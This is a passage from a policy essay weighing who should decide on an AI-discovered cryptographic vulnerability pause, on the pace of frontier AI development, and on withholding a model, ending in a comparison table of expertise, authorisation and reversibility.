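The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes the second point more bluntly in the Reuters report, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed.

Whether a pause makes people safer depends on how likely spies are to steal the results. Suppose that without the companies' research, defenders would start replacing an old system late, leaving a 40% chance that attackers find and use a weakness first. An early warning cuts this to 10%. But the research also creates something to steal, and a thief could attack at once. If t is the chance of theft, the total danger with the research is

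t + (1 − t) × 10%

This is below 40% as long as t is below one third, so the research is worth a considerable risk of theft.

Since the public warning of 2 December, defenders have known that they have to move, so more research on the old systems might now reduce the danger only from 15% to 10%. The chance of theft would then have to be below about 6%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Goldwasser's argument now applies best to research on the new standards. Everyone is about to depend on those standards, and a general pause would leave them less thoroughly tested.

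A source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The pause covers only cryptography, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic has lost two thirds of its general lead. In cryptography, though, a rival could catch up quickly.

The companies decided to report the weaknesses, and decided with the government what to tell the public. All of them had relevant expertise. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. But being good at finding weaknesses doesn't make the NSA a neutral judge of when to reveal them, because it also reads other countries' communications and can gain from unfixed weaknesses.

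The democratic authorisation was partial. The NSA answers to an elected president, but its request did not have the force of law. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord, which is voluntary. The companies' joint statement cited Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, so they may have complied with the pause without agreeing with it. Sam Altman sounded more willing in a podcast broadcast the next day. He said the government had "correctly" claimed the decision about how such work is done and who sees what when.

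Telling the government first and withholding the methods seems right, because the companies can publish the methods later but can't take them back. For future cases, Congress could delegate the decision to a small panel that includes cryptographers who work for neither the NSA nor the AI companies. The panel could delay publication or order a brief pause in a particular line of research. Each order would lapse after 90 days unless the panel renewed it. The NSA would advise the panel, and congressional committees would see the evidence. A citizens' assembly couldn't examine secret methods in time, but it could discuss in advance whether officials may exploit a weakness before warning people about it.

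A secret panel might become expert rule in practice. Congress could abolish it at any time, but members who heard about the danger only from the panel and the NSA might never learn of a reason to do so. Publishing the panel's reasoning after organisations had replaced the vulnerable systems would expose mistakes, though perhaps years too late. The panel could also drive away talent. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified.

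### The pace of frontier development

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Landemore and Tang write in their essay on a global assembly that he also spoke of "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits and of coordination between countries. Within hours Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

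The executives had not agreed on a speed. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI had already used the word in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work after the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's skill at hacking. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had even paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A single company can therefore slow down when it sees a specific danger, but that doesn't set a pace for its rivals.

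METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise, because the commitment that Landemore and Tang describe was about access for evaluators, and much of the speed-up may have come before September. The estimate covers only one company and only tasks with clear goals, so it doesn't mean that all AI is advancing twice as fast or that the danger has doubled.

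But it does suggest how far a slow decision could fall behind. If the faster rate continued, a law that took 18 months to pass would come after three years' worth of progress at the old rate.

On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought building smarter AI was imperative, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their proposal for "evolving limits" and for requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before companies pass each new capability threshold. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as one way to track progress. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. That seems too harsh if someone independent has to approve each step, but he would be right if developers could raise the limits whenever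 they reached them.

Experts can help estimate how fast models are improving, whether more time would make them safer, and whether inspectors could detect a company that cheated. AI researchers know less about how the Chinese government would respond to an American slowdown. Even with perfect forecasts, people would still have to decide how long patients should wait for new treatments in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, how much a national lead is worth, and whether anyone should build a system far more capable than its overseers.

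Each company has been deciding its own pace, with technical expertise but no democratic authorisation to set the pace for everyone. The NSA has reportedly held up some models, which suggests that the government has some influence, but reviewing models one at a time doesn't set an overall pace. Executives can't solve this by agreeing among themselves to limit output, because such an agreement may break competition law and they would still be choosing the pace for everyone else.

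Legislation fits this decision best. The pace of AI affects nearly everyone for years, and legislators can debate it without knowing how any model works in detail. If they slow development too much, they can relax the rule later, but if they slow it too little, the mistake could be permanent. An assembly could first consider how much risk and delay people would accept, and Landemore and Tang's global version might help persuade other countries. Legislators could then tie the limits to measured capabilities instead of dates, so a sudden acceleration wouldn't make the law obsolete. They would need technical advisers from outside the companies, and a regulator with the power to halt development briefly while they debated.

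An American law can't slow Chinese companies, and this is a serious objection. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and halves its pace while China keeps going at the same speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after six months. Congress could apply the limits only if China adopts comparable ones that inspectors can verify, but China might never agree, and the race would continue in the meantime. Whether a three-month lead is worth the risk of racing is partly a value judgment, so fear of losing the lead isn't a reason to leave the decision to the companies.

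### The three cases compared

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cryptographic weaknesses | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, with the US government | Each company for itself |
| **Expertise** | Yes, on the model's behaviour | Yes, on the mathematics and security | Yes, on their own models; much less on other countries' reactions |
| **Democratic authorisation** | None, though a company needs none to hold a model back | Partial, through officials who answer to the president | None for the overall pace |
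| **Urgency** | Weeks | Days for a warning, months for repairs | Months to years |
| **Need for secrecy** | Some | High | Low |
| **Reversibility** | OpenAI can release a model later but can't undo harm from a release | Companies can publish a method later but can't withdraw it | Governments can end a slowdown but can't undo a catastrophe |
| **Best arrangement** | Delegation to a regulator | Delegation to a panel, with orders that expire | Legislation, after an assembly on acceptable risk |
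| **Main objection** | Companies may test less to avoid a block | The public can't check the panel in time | Other countries may not slow down |
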